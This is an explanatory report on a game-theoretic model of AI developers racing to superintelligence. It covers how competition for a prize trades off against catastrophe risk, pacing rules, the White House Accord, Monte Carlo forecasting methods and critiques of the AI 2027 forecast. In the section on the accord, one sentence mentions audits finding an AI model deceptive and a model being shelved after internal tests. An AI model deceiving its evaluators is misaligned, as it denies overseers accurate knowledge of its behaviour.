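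A developer that goes slower therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer exposed to dangerous models. At racing speed, one more month removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard through extra knowledge and adds about 0.026 through extra exposure. Gan calls the difference, 8.3 percent a month, the *value of a month*. If every developer took one more month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent.

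### A prize for arriving early

So far nothing in the model makes developers hurry except impatience. The contest adds a commercial prize, and a developer that arrives in month T wins it with probability

e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all developers).

The *contest sensitivity*, κ, sets how much an early arrival helps. At κ = 0 the winner is random, and when κ is very large the first to arrive almost always wins. In the baseline κ is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time. A lead matters less here than in *Racing to the precipice*, where even the smallest lead decides the winner.

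Each developer maximises the product of its chance of surviving and what it expects to own if it survives. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times as much as the rest of the business. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. When three developers go at the same speed, each contributes a third of the industry's hazard.

### Borrowed, assumed and fitted numbers

The forecast behind the model comes from the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In August it published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes measures that the United States could adopt alone. The four borrowed inputs come from a worked example in that post, not from the Plan A scenario.

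| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff period at full speed** | 18 months | Worked example |
| **Catastrophe probability at full speed** | 75% | Worked example |
| **Catastrophe probability under regulation** | 40% | Worked example, applied to a different policy |
| **Number of developers** | 3 | Worked example |
| **Doubling time of computing power** | 6 months | Assumed |
| **Safety share** | 5% | Assumed |
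| **Prize as a share of the industry's value** | 50% | Assumed |
| **Discount rate** | 3% a year | Assumed |
| **Research share when racing** | 50% | Imposed |
| **Safety knowledge gained per month** | 0.086 | Fitted to the 40% |
| **Contest sensitivity, κ** | 0.075 | Fitted to the 50% research share |

The AI Futures Project said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, and offered the figures only as an example. Gan also describes the figures as a scenario rather than estimates.

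The 40 percent figure needs the most care. In the example, it is the risk that remains if outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government caps it, and the United States stays ahead of China. Gan reinterprets it as the risk after a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, with safety research continuing, and works out how productive that research must be for the risk to be 40 percent. The fitted value matters a great deal because delay reduces risk only through safety research. If that research taught developers nothing, an extra month would only add exposure, so racing developers would not slow down and an industry-wide rule would not require them to.

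### When one more month is worth waiting for

Suppose three developers are racing level and one considers arriving a month later.

1. Its chance of winning the prize falls by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points.
2. If the rest of its business is worth 1 and the prize 3, it previously expected 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. It now expects 0.05 less, a loss of 2.5 percent.
3. Waiting costs another 0.25 percent through discounting, which brings the total loss to 2.75 percent.
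4. In return, the industry becomes safer. But this developer produces only a third of the hazard, so a month worth V when everyone waits is worth V/3 when it waits alone.

The developer accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V has to be at least 8.25 percent. For any number of developers, N, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan calls the right-hand side the *hurdle*. With three developers it has three parts. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percent. Another 0.50 percent arises because two thirds of the benefit of a developer's caution goes to its rivals. The contest supplies the remaining 7.5 percent.

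Under a common rule, all three developers wait together. The hazard falls by the full V, no developer's odds of winning change, and the only downside is that the payoff comes later. The hurdle is then 0.25 percent, so the industry would accept a month of delay for one thirty-third of the safety gain that a racing developer would require.

In the baseline, V rises with the research share. Racing developers therefore keep adding research until V reaches 8.25 percent, which happens at a research share of 50 percent. Under the common rule, they stop at 0.06 percent.

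### How fast they go

| | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four or five developers racing** | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| **Three developers racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Two developers racing** | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| **Three developers, with the prize decided by lottery** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
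| **Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay** | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If one of three developers drops out, the hurdle falls from 8.25 percent to 5 percent, so the risk in the model falls from 75 percent to 53 percent. A forecaster who kept the research share at 50 percent would still report 75 percent. Adding a fourth developer to the original three raises the hurdle to 10.6 percent, which raises the research share to the maximum that a 5 percent safety share allows.

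These comparisons assume that the total hazard stays the same however many developers share it. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, the contest's part of the hurdle is highest with three developers, so a fourth entrant may lead the others to slow down. In the cases Gan tried, from one to five developers, total risk still rises with each extra developer because there are more sources of danger.

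A research share of 0.06 percent still allows substantial research, because computing power that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of it is more than all the computing power the developer had at the start. One weakness of the result is that it assumes this growth continues. Developers buy chips largely to train better models, so they might not keep doubling their computing power for almost six years under a rule that stops them from using it that way. If growth slowed, the takeoff period would be longer still.

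The common rule also maximises only the developers' joint payoff, which leaves out consumers' gains from better AI and everyone else's losses from a catastrophe.

The share of the racing that the prize explains depends on whether the contest is removed before or after developers start counting all the hazard their own research adds, instead of a third of it. Deciding the prize by lottery first closes 91 percent of the gap between the 75 percent risk and the 6 percent risk. If developers first count all the hazard, risk falls to 33 percent with the contest still running, which leaves the contest responsible for only 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A developer that counts a third of the hazard gives three times the weight to every gain from speed, including the gain in its odds of winning. Forecasters should be wary of any claim that competition for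 profit causes an exact fraction of the risk.

### Safety gains that developers spend on speed

If safety research becomes more productive, developers have less reason to wait. Each month of research does more to protect later models, but it also leaves less hazard for the next month's research to remove. At 50 percent research, V falls below the 8.25 percent hurdle, so developers speed up until V returns to that level.

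| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share after developers respond | Risk after developers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25% lower** | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| **Baseline** | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| **25% higher** | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| **50% higher** | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| **Doubled** | 32% | 95% | 44% |

If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, a forecast that holds development speed fixed predicts that risk will fall by 12 percentage points. In the model, developers respond by finishing in about 17 months instead of 18, and risk falls by only 9 points. In the three rows where safety research improves, faster development cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the predicted reduction in risk. The forecast's error is larger for larger improvements, and reaches 12 points if AI doubles the productivity of safety research.

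Devoting more computing power to safety has a similar effect. If a regulator makes every developer raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, with the extra computing power taken from serving customers, Gan's equations give a risk of about 46 percent with research held at 50 percent. In equilibrium, however, developers also raise research to 75 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, and the risk is 54 percent.

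The direction of this response isn't certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where developers can react to each other, faster safety progress favours pacing. In Gan's model, developers choose one research share for the whole takeoff period, so they can't react. The offset therefore applies to developers that are already racing, and it might not hold if better safety research persuaded them to stop.

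### One developer's restraint against a rule for all

A developer that wants to reduce the danger can slow down on its own. In the table, one of three developers limits its research share, and the other two choose their best response. The last column shows the resulting reduction in risk as a share of the reduction under the common rule.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one developer slows | Risk if all do | Share of the reduction achieved alone |
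|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one careful developer is compared with three, most of the reduction in risk comes from the two that didn't volunteer. In the top row, the risk would have been about 61 percent if the rivals had stayed at 50 percent, and their slowing accounts for only the last four percentage points of the reduction.

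The other two developers slow down because, once one competitor is far behind, each of them has close to an even chance of the prize, and another month's lead adds proportionally less to what it expects to win. The usual fear is that rivals will instead rush to exploit the opportunity. By the measure of response strength used for testing, the two match 30 percent of the cut in the top row, 13 percent in the middle row and 10 percent in the bottom row.

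A forecaster shouldn't rely on the direction of rivals' response, because it depends on how valuable the prize is. When one of N developers makes a small cut, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the rest of a developer's business, and speed up if it is worth less. With three developers the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline value of this ratio, so a small cut produces no first-order response. If the prize were worth twice the rest of the business, a small cut by one developer would make the others speed up.

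Restraint also puts a developer at a disadvantage. In the top row, the restrained developer arrives about four years after its rivals and has just over a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. The payoffs below use Gan's formula for developers with only two options, racing at 50 percent or keeping to 0.06 percent, and set the value of a surviving business without the prize at 1.

| | Expected payoff to one developer |
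|---|---|
| **It races while the other two keep to the rule** | 2.24 |
| **All three keep to the rule** | 1.59 |
| **All three race** | 0.48 |
| **It keeps to the rule while the other two race** | 0.34 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The common rule is worth more than three times as much to each developer as racing, but any one of them would gain another 41 percent by breaking it. In this model, a voluntary promise to go slower would therefore fail, even though everyone would want it kept.

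The AI Futures Project suggests that a binding rule might require developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as employees would check the split. According to the table, limiting every developer to 5 percent for capabilities would cut the risk to 40 percent, even with no increase in safety research. In the model, the takeoff period would last about 33 months.

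But the AI Futures Project prefers a direct cap on risk, once assessors are competent enough to enforce it. A constant research share adds most of its extra time at low levels of capability, and the group thinks time is more useful later, when smarter AI can do much of the safety research. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research is equally productive throughout, so in that respect an early delay is as useful as a late one. If the group is right, the 69-month rule is probably less effective than it looks, and a rule that allowed fast progress early and forced slow progress late would do better.

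### Publishing every finding at once

Open publication can slow the race without limiting anyone's research. Suppose all developers publish every capability finding immediately and work from one shared frontier. No developer can get ahead, so moving faster doesn't improve anyone's odds of winning. Each developer's research also advances everyone's models and adds to the one hazard they all face, so each has to weigh the full danger. The hurdle drops to 0.25 percent, and the average research share settles at 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

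A published test score may make a rival hurry, but a published finding closes the gap.

The result holds only if developers publish all their findings immediately. If they could hold findings back for three months, a developer's chance of winning the prize could rise from 33 percent to as much as 39 percent, which would restore part of the reward for speed. Developers might also keep their most valuable research private.

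Another problem is that Gan sets the shared frontier's speed by the average developer's research, so three developers pooling their findings advance no faster than one working alone. In practice, pooling would speed them up by saving a lot of duplicated work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argues that most progress in AI has come from researchers giving their insights away, and wants penalties for doing so. Publication was supposed to end the race, but it would speed it up unless developers offset the faster progress by cutting their research, as the model predicts.

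The AI Futures Project relies on the same incentive more narrowly. It would require developers to publish the results of their mandatory safety research, and most of the code, because a developer that used the computing power meant for that research to improve capabilities would then supply all the computing power but share the benefit with its competitors. If the United States acted alone, the project would not require developers to publish everything, since Chinese developers could also read it.

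### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan quotes the text and sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
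- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. For now it is voluntary and carries no penalties, though the companies write that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

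Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. Each developer still chooses its own research share and gains as much from speeding up as before, so the hurdle stays at 8.25 percent. Writing the four layers into law would not change that. The audits could reduce risk by making developers do more safety research. But even if they raised the safety share fivefold, to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited research.

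This conclusion follows from how the race model is built and isn't evidence about the accord itself. Developers in the race model choose only a research share, so a policy that doesn't mention research shares can't affect their speed. Real audits could affect it, because an auditor who finds that an AI model is deceptive might delay that model by weeks, much as OpenAI's internal tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Regular meetings could also give developers a place to negotiate a common pace, although Gan cites lawyers who think that meeting to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

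Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more favourable, calling the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The two assessments are compatible. A forecaster could reasonably assume that the accord adds some safety effort, then let developers' speed respond to that effort, and should expect the response to remove about a quarter of the benefit.

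### The 50 percent is an assumption

It would be easy to read these results as showing that competition makes developers spend half their computing power on research. Gan imposes the 50 percent and then finds the value of κ that makes it an equilibrium:

κπ = (V − Nr) / (N − 1) = (8.25% − 0.75%) / 2 = 3.75%.

The model could have reproduced many other research shares just as well. If racing developers had spent 25 percent of their computing power on research, κ would have been 0.061, and if they had spent 75 percent, 0.082. The exercise does show that if developers put half their computing power into research while knowing the danger is as large as the forecast implies, impatience can't be the reason, because it supplies only 0.25 of the 8.25 percentage points.

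The fit also can't estimate κ separately from the size of the prize, because only their product enters the formula. Halving the prize relative to the industry's value and doubling the contest's sensitivity would produce the same race.

To test the model, a forecaster needs evidence about κ that doesn't come from research shares, and market share might provide it. If developers that reached some level of capability a year before a rival later won the larger share of customers 5 times out of 7, that would support odds of 2.5 to 1. A dozen such comparisons would leave a wide margin of error in κ, and the model's results are sensitive to κ. With κ at half its fitted value, research falls to 8 percent and risk to 49 percent. With κ doubled, research reaches its 95 percent limit and risk rises to 81 percent.

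The model uses one number for both the danger developers perceive, which affects their choices, and the actual danger, which the forecast should reflect. Gan also fits a version in which the full-speed probability is 25 percent. The value of a month at the racing share is then only 1.7 percent, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain the same research share. By the formula above, κ would be about 0.01, and a year's head start would improve a developer's odds by only about 12 percent.

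If developers privately think the risk is 25 percent and the forecaster thinks it is 75 percent, the forecaster will greatly overestimate κ. The forecaster will then overestimate how much a merger or a smaller prize would slow the race, and miss that convincing developers of the danger would be an easier way to slow it.

### Where the fit breaks down

For some inputs, no value of κ makes 50 percent research an equilibrium.

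| Input | Baseline | The fit fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff period at full speed** | 18 months | Below about 13 months |
| **Catastrophe probability at full speed** | 75% | Below about 11.8% |
| **Catastrophe probability after a 12-month pause** | 40% | Above about 49% |
| **Share of hazard from having dangerous models, rather than improving them** | 50% | Above about 79% |

A short takeoff period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk. In a nine-month takeoff, exposure cancels more than half the benefit of extra safety knowledge. The value of a month also peaks when research is at 16 percent and falls from there. A developer whose rivals spend 50 percent would then do better either by slowing almost to zero or by going as fast as it can, so 50 percent isn't stable.

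The failure at low probabilities has a different cause. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 10 percent, a month of delay is worth only 0.63 percent, which is less than the 0.75 percent that comes from impatience and the shared hazard alone. Developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even if the winner were chosen by lottery. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe range from 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous, but a developer that shared them might hurry even without a rival.

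Neither failure means that developers stop racing. If κ stays at 0.075 instead of being refitted, a race exists at every takeoff length Gan tried. Developers spend 95 percent on research when a full-speed takeoff takes 9 or 12 months, and 33 percent when it takes 36. Holding κ fixed is also the more sensible way to use the model, since κ describes how customers reward a head start and has no obvious reason to change with the length of the takeoff. Forecasters will often need to vary that length, because the AI Futures Model's own median forecasts for it range from 9 to 18 months.

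The model's outcome also depends on how productive safety research is. If its productivity is three quarters of the fitted value, developers race at the maximum. At half the fitted value, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three developers choose the same share.

### Revenue and foreign rivals

In this model, any computing power a developer doesn't use for research or safety goes to customers. Serving them adds nothing to its payoff, which counts only what the developer owns at the end of the takeoff period. Gan therefore has to hold the safety share fixed, because a developer free to choose it would move all the computing power it gives to customers into safety.

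Adding revenue to the model could change the fit in either direction. Moving chips from customers to research would reduce revenue immediately, so the model would need an even stronger contest to explain a 50 percent research share. But better models also sell for more, which rewards speed whether or not there is a prize to win. A forecaster with access to a developer's accounts could estimate both effects. Without that access, it is safer to treat κ as representing every incentive for speed, not just rivalry.

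Leaving out foreign rivals undermines the policy results more. The 69-month rule applies to three American developers, on the assumption that nobody else finishes first. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. A Chinese developer that started a year behind and then went at full speed would finish in month 30, more than three years before the Americans.

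A rule that lasted 69 months would need something like the agreement in Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both could inspect, and raise a shared ceiling on capability together. It calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would leave enough time for such a rule. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected such cooperation around the time of the accord.

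The row with at most 12 months' delay is therefore a better starting point for a rule that covers only American developers. It gives a 47 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 6 percent, and that estimate still leaves out any danger from the Chinese developer's own models.

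## Running the race model inside a Monte Carlo forecast and testing it

Gan's race model gives one answer for each set of inputs. A forecaster is usually unsure about many of these inputs, including how dangerous the AI models are, how many developers will stay in the race and how much a head start is worth. A Monte Carlo forecast draws new values for all of them in every run. If the forecaster also solves the race model again in every run, developers' choices can vary with the inputs.

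### One run, step by step

1. Draw the technical inputs, such as the growth of computing power and the hazard at each level of capability. Draw the state of the race as well: the number of developers, the gaps between them and their enmity.
2. Draw what developers believe about these inputs, which may differ from the true values in that run.
3. Solve for each developer's choices, given its beliefs.
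4. Move forward by a month or a quarter. Add up the hazard and update capabilities, safety knowledge and the gaps.
5. Solve for the choices again with the new gaps, and continue until a catastrophe or the end date.
6. Repeat the run with the same draws but with developers' choices held fixed, and report both results.

The forecast needs to update the gap between developers because their choices change it. Suppose a developer starts six months ahead and tests each model for half a month plus a quarter of a month for every month of its lead. Its rival always tests for half a month, and each month the developer tests beyond that shortens its lead by a month. The developer tests its first model for 2 months, which cuts its lead to 4.5 months, so it tests the next for 1.6 months. Over four models it does 6.1 months of testing and still has a lead of 1.9 months. A forecaster who calculated testing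 time only once, at the start, would predict 8 months of testing and no remaining lead.

Using the same random draws with developers' strategic responses switched on and off reduces the noise in the comparison. If each run ends in either catastrophe or survival and the risk is about 35 percent, an estimate from a thousand runs has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two independent sets of a thousand runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a true effect of four points could easily be estimated as two or six. Recording each run's probability of catastrophe, instead of drawing a yes or no, also reduces the noise.

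### Four draws and an average

The simplest version of *Racing to the precipice*, in which enmity is 1 and no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own, gives a risk of 1 − µ/n, or 0 if that is negative. n is the number of developers, and µ is larger when they differ more in capability. Suppose µ is 1 or 3, n is 2 or 4, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| | Two developers | Four developers |
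|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1** | 50% | 75% |
| **µ = 3** | 0% | 25% |

The mean risk is 37.5 percent. A forecaster who fixes behaviour at its value for average inputs (µ = 2 and n = 3) gets 33 percent in every run.

The means differ by only four points because two larger errors partly cancel. Using the average number of developers overstates the risk by 8 points, because going from two developers to three changes µ/n by more than going from three to four. Using average inputs also ignores the floor of zero on risk. Without the floor, the pair µ = 3 and n = 2 would count as a risk of −50 percent and pull the mean down by 12.5 points. With other values the errors might not cancel, and the larger one is hard to guess in advance.

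The draws also show that µ is more worth studying than n. Learning that µ was 1 would raise the forecast to 62.5 percent, and learning that it was 3 would lower it to 12.5 percent. Learning n would move the forecast only to 25 or 50 percent.

So far µ and n have varied independently, but they may be linked. If ideas spread easily, many developers can reach the frontier and they will all be about equally capable, so a low µ goes with a high n. The two possible risks are then 75 and 0 percent. If a low µ goes with a low n instead, they are 50 and 25 percent. The mean is 37.5 percent either way, but someone who would act only if the risk could exceed 60 percent should act in the first case and not in the second. (The equal means are a coincidence. If µ were 1 or 2, they would be 37.5 and 50 percent.)

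All these figures assume that developers know µ even though the forecaster doesn't. If developers are as unsure as the forecaster whether µ is 1 or 3, they have to choose one level of safety for both cases. The same tradeoff that gave s = µ/n now gives s = 1.5/n, so the risk is 25 percent with two developers and 62.5 percent with four. The mean rises to about 44 percent. The forecast therefore needs to draw developers' beliefs about µ separately from µ itself.

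### When a draw has two equilibria

Suppose in some draws developers could either race, with a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, or pace, with a 10 percent risk. The forecast risk for those draws is 25 percent if the chance of racing is 30 percent, and 45 percent if that chance is 70 percent. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every technical input and still differ by 20 percentage points because they disagree about whether developers will trust each other.

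The forecaster should therefore report the two branches separately, along with the chance of each. Readers can then substitute their own chance of racing, and can see whether a policy makes racing less likely or less dangerous. An agreement that lowered the chance of racing from 70 to 30 percent would cut the overall risk from 45 to 25 percent. If the chance of racing stayed at 70 percent, better safeguards that lowered the risk under racing from 60 to 40 percent would cut the overall risk from 45 to 31 percent.

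The weights need evidence too. In the stag hunt with a payoff of 2.5 for releasing alone, a developer tests only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will test too. Suppose each developer's confidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent, so that it passes this threshold 58 percent of the time, and suppose the developers race whenever either falls short. If they form their views separately, both pass 34 percent of the time and the forecast is 43 percent. If they read the same news and always share the same view, both pass 58 percent of the time and the forecast is 31 percent.

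A run should normally stay in the branch it starts in, since neither developer gains by being the only one to leave an equilibrium. If the forecaster redraws the branch every month at even odds, only one run in 4,096 will pace for a whole year, and nearly every run will have the same mixture of racing and pacing. A run should switch when its equilibrium disappears, for example because the hazard has passed Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff. A major event, such as a treaty, could also justify a switch.

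A program that searches for an equilibrium usually reports the first one it finds, so it can miss a second. If every search starts with developers at full speed, the program may never find pacing, so the forecaster should start some searches with developers at a standstill. Some draws may have no solution of the kind the program looks for, as Gan found when safety research was half as productive. Discarding those draws can bias the forecast. Suppose 800 of 1,000 runs have an average risk of 30 percent and the other 200 fail. Leaving out the failed runs gives a forecast of 30 percent, but if those runs were the most dangerous ones, with an average risk of 80 percent, the forecast should be 40 percent.

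### Counting the same competition twice

METR's trend already includes the effect of competition, so adding a separate effect for racing counts it twice. If a forecaster takes the trend's doubling time of 131 days and makes growth 20 percent faster to account for racing, the forecast time horizon after two years is more than double what the trend implies.

To check for this error, the forecaster can set the number of developers and the gaps between them to today's values and see whether the model reproduces today's trend. If it runs faster, the forecaster is counting the same competition in both the trend and the game. The forecaster can fix this by using the game only to adjust the trend when the competition changes. In Gan's model, for instance, the takeoff period is 54 percent longer with two racing developers than with three. If three are racing now, the forecaster should keep the trend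 unchanged while three remain and lengthen the takeoff period by 54 percent in runs where one drops out.

Prices create a similar problem, because running a model of a given ability gets cheaper as chips improve, algorithms improve and rivals undercut each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 paper in which Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effect of undercutting by looking only at open models, whose prices are presumably closer to cost. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they found that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. A forecaster who plans to model a price war should start from a figure like this instead of the raw fall in prices.

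### The wrong players, and companies with several minds

A model with the wrong set of players can't explain some of the responses it is supposed to predict. In a model with only American developers, for instance, Sam Altman's promise to bring releases forward after DeepSeek's R1 came out would look like a random event.

AI 2027 followed a single leading company. Eli Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI was probably ahead when the group began writing in early 2024. By publication the race looked closer, but changing the number of companies would have affected the whole story. Lifland now thinks the group could have foreseen a close race, because no company was going to have most of the computing power. Lifland said a close race would probably shrink the gap between internal and public models and widen the range of possible outcomes.

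The number of developers is easy to change in a simulation, so the forecaster should rerun it with one more and one fewer. If this changes the forecast more than varying any technical input does, the headline result needs to state which developers it assumes are in the race.

Race models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker with one set of aims. Suppose a developer has five leaders who would accept delays of 1, 2, 3, 8 and 10 weeks to test a model. If they decide by majority, they will delay for three weeks. If the most cautious leader is replaced by someone who would accept only one week, the delay falls to two weeks, even though no rival has changed its behavior.

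This failure shows up when a developer changes its conduct though no rival has moved, or responds months late or in only one part of the company. The forecaster can allow for it by sampling a delay before each response and occasionally changing a developer's response rule at random. Training and release may need separate rules if different people decide on them.

### Forecasts that change the race

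Developers read forecasts, so a widely read forecast can help cause a race by convincing them that their rivals will race. In the stag hunt above, lowering a developer's confidence in its rival's restraint from 70 to 60 percent is enough to make it race. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 got more attention than the group expected, at about the 90th percentile of its predictions.

Publishing a forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. Suppose the chance of racing would be 70 percent if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast lowers that chance by half a point because alarmed developers start to negotiate. Publishing a forecast of 70 percent would then lower the real chance to 35 percent. Only a forecast of about 47 percent would still be correct after publication.

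Finding that figure would require knowing how readers react to the forecast. Publishing the separate branches is safer, because a 60 percent risk under racing and a 10 percent risk under pacing can both stay correct even if publication changes whether developers race or pace. A forecaster could look for this effect by checking whether developers cite the forecast and whether its errors grow after publication in the direction that readers' reactions would push them.

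Publishing data can also change how developers act. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and is taken before the later stages of training. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's curve and described this as "responding in kind" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

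That is unusually direct evidence of one developer responding to another, because Kaplan named the cause. There may have been other causes, since Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its scores a few days earlier, and METR's Ajeya Cotra had said she hoped other companies would follow OpenAI.

### A trend that broke in February 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR has since put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

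The break fits several explanations equally well. One, which a forecaster with a race model might infer, is that OpenAI sped up to keep ahead of Anthropic.

| Possible cause of the break | What to expect next | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI moved resources into pretraining because of a rival** | Progress depends on the gap between them | Budgets that changed soon after a rival's gain |
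| **OpenAI fixed old problems and caught up** | Progress slows once the backlog is gone | Records showing that most of the ideas were a year or two old |
| **AI began to speed up research** | Progress stays fast or gets faster | Similar breaks at other developers with equally good AI |
| **The measurement is misleading** | Nothing in particular | No break on other sets of text |

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, makes the case for catching up. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, gw writes, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A few larger training runs could then have produced the rest of the improvement. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR's report should have included it as the explanation to beat.

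The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports Ord's concern, doubts he is right but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

Other measures are inconclusive. Techkoll reports that two indices of overall capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, a skill that can improve their scores without changing the loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and the two companies used different text. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

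Combining developers into one industry trend can make the cause of a speedup even harder to find. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* looks at each developer separately and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning reached it later. Each developer became the frontier after its own speedup, but each sped up only once. A forecaster who treated both speedups as one developer's would think that progress was about four times as fast as before the first, when it is only about twice as fast.

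Even when people agree on what caused an acceleration in AI progress, part of it can depend on a developer's strategic choice. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more computing power for research as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this lowers AI's share to below half. In one of Tadepalli's models, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. The rest of the increase depends on the developer's decision to buy chips, which rivals can influence.

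*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI did the extra research has to conclude that research now produces more progress than expected. Both explanations, more research by AI and more progress from research, imply that the loop is stronger than forecasters thought. But they attribute this to different parts of the loop, so they would predict different effects from a change such as a cut in computing power.

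### What titotal found in the AI 2027 model

A Monte Carlo forecast can include thousands of runs without testing its most important assumption. A computational physicist who writes as titotal found an example in the timelines model behind AI 2027. One of the model's main versions assumes that the length of task AI can complete, called its time horizon, keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

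The model drew many of its inputs at random but kept that 10 percent fixed. Lifland told AXRP that the group had chosen a value that seemed roughly reasonable. The spread of results therefore did not reflect the effect of changing it to 5 percent, which would have moved the point of infinity from 45 months to 90.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress had been going well over 50 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI was speeding up research on algorithms by 3 to 30 percent. And titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

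Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that titotal had found real mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. They didn't accept that the mistakes overturned their main conclusion, that AI able to replace programmers by 2027 was a serious possibility. They also asked what titotal would use instead, since people have to make decisions using some model. Lifland thinks a forecast should include a best guess for every factor that matters, while titotal thinks each added factor needs its own justification and that extra detail can make a weak forecast look rigorous.

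The model's later history supports both sides. Lifland told AXRP that in the original model, AI that doubled the speed of research also doubled the speed of progress, which ignored the fact that ideas get harder to find. Correcting this was one of the main reasons the group's later model gave later dates. Outside criticism had helped the group find errors in the original. But the later model underestimated how much AI would be speeding up research by the autumn of 2026, so correcting an error in a complicated model didn't make its next forecast accurate.

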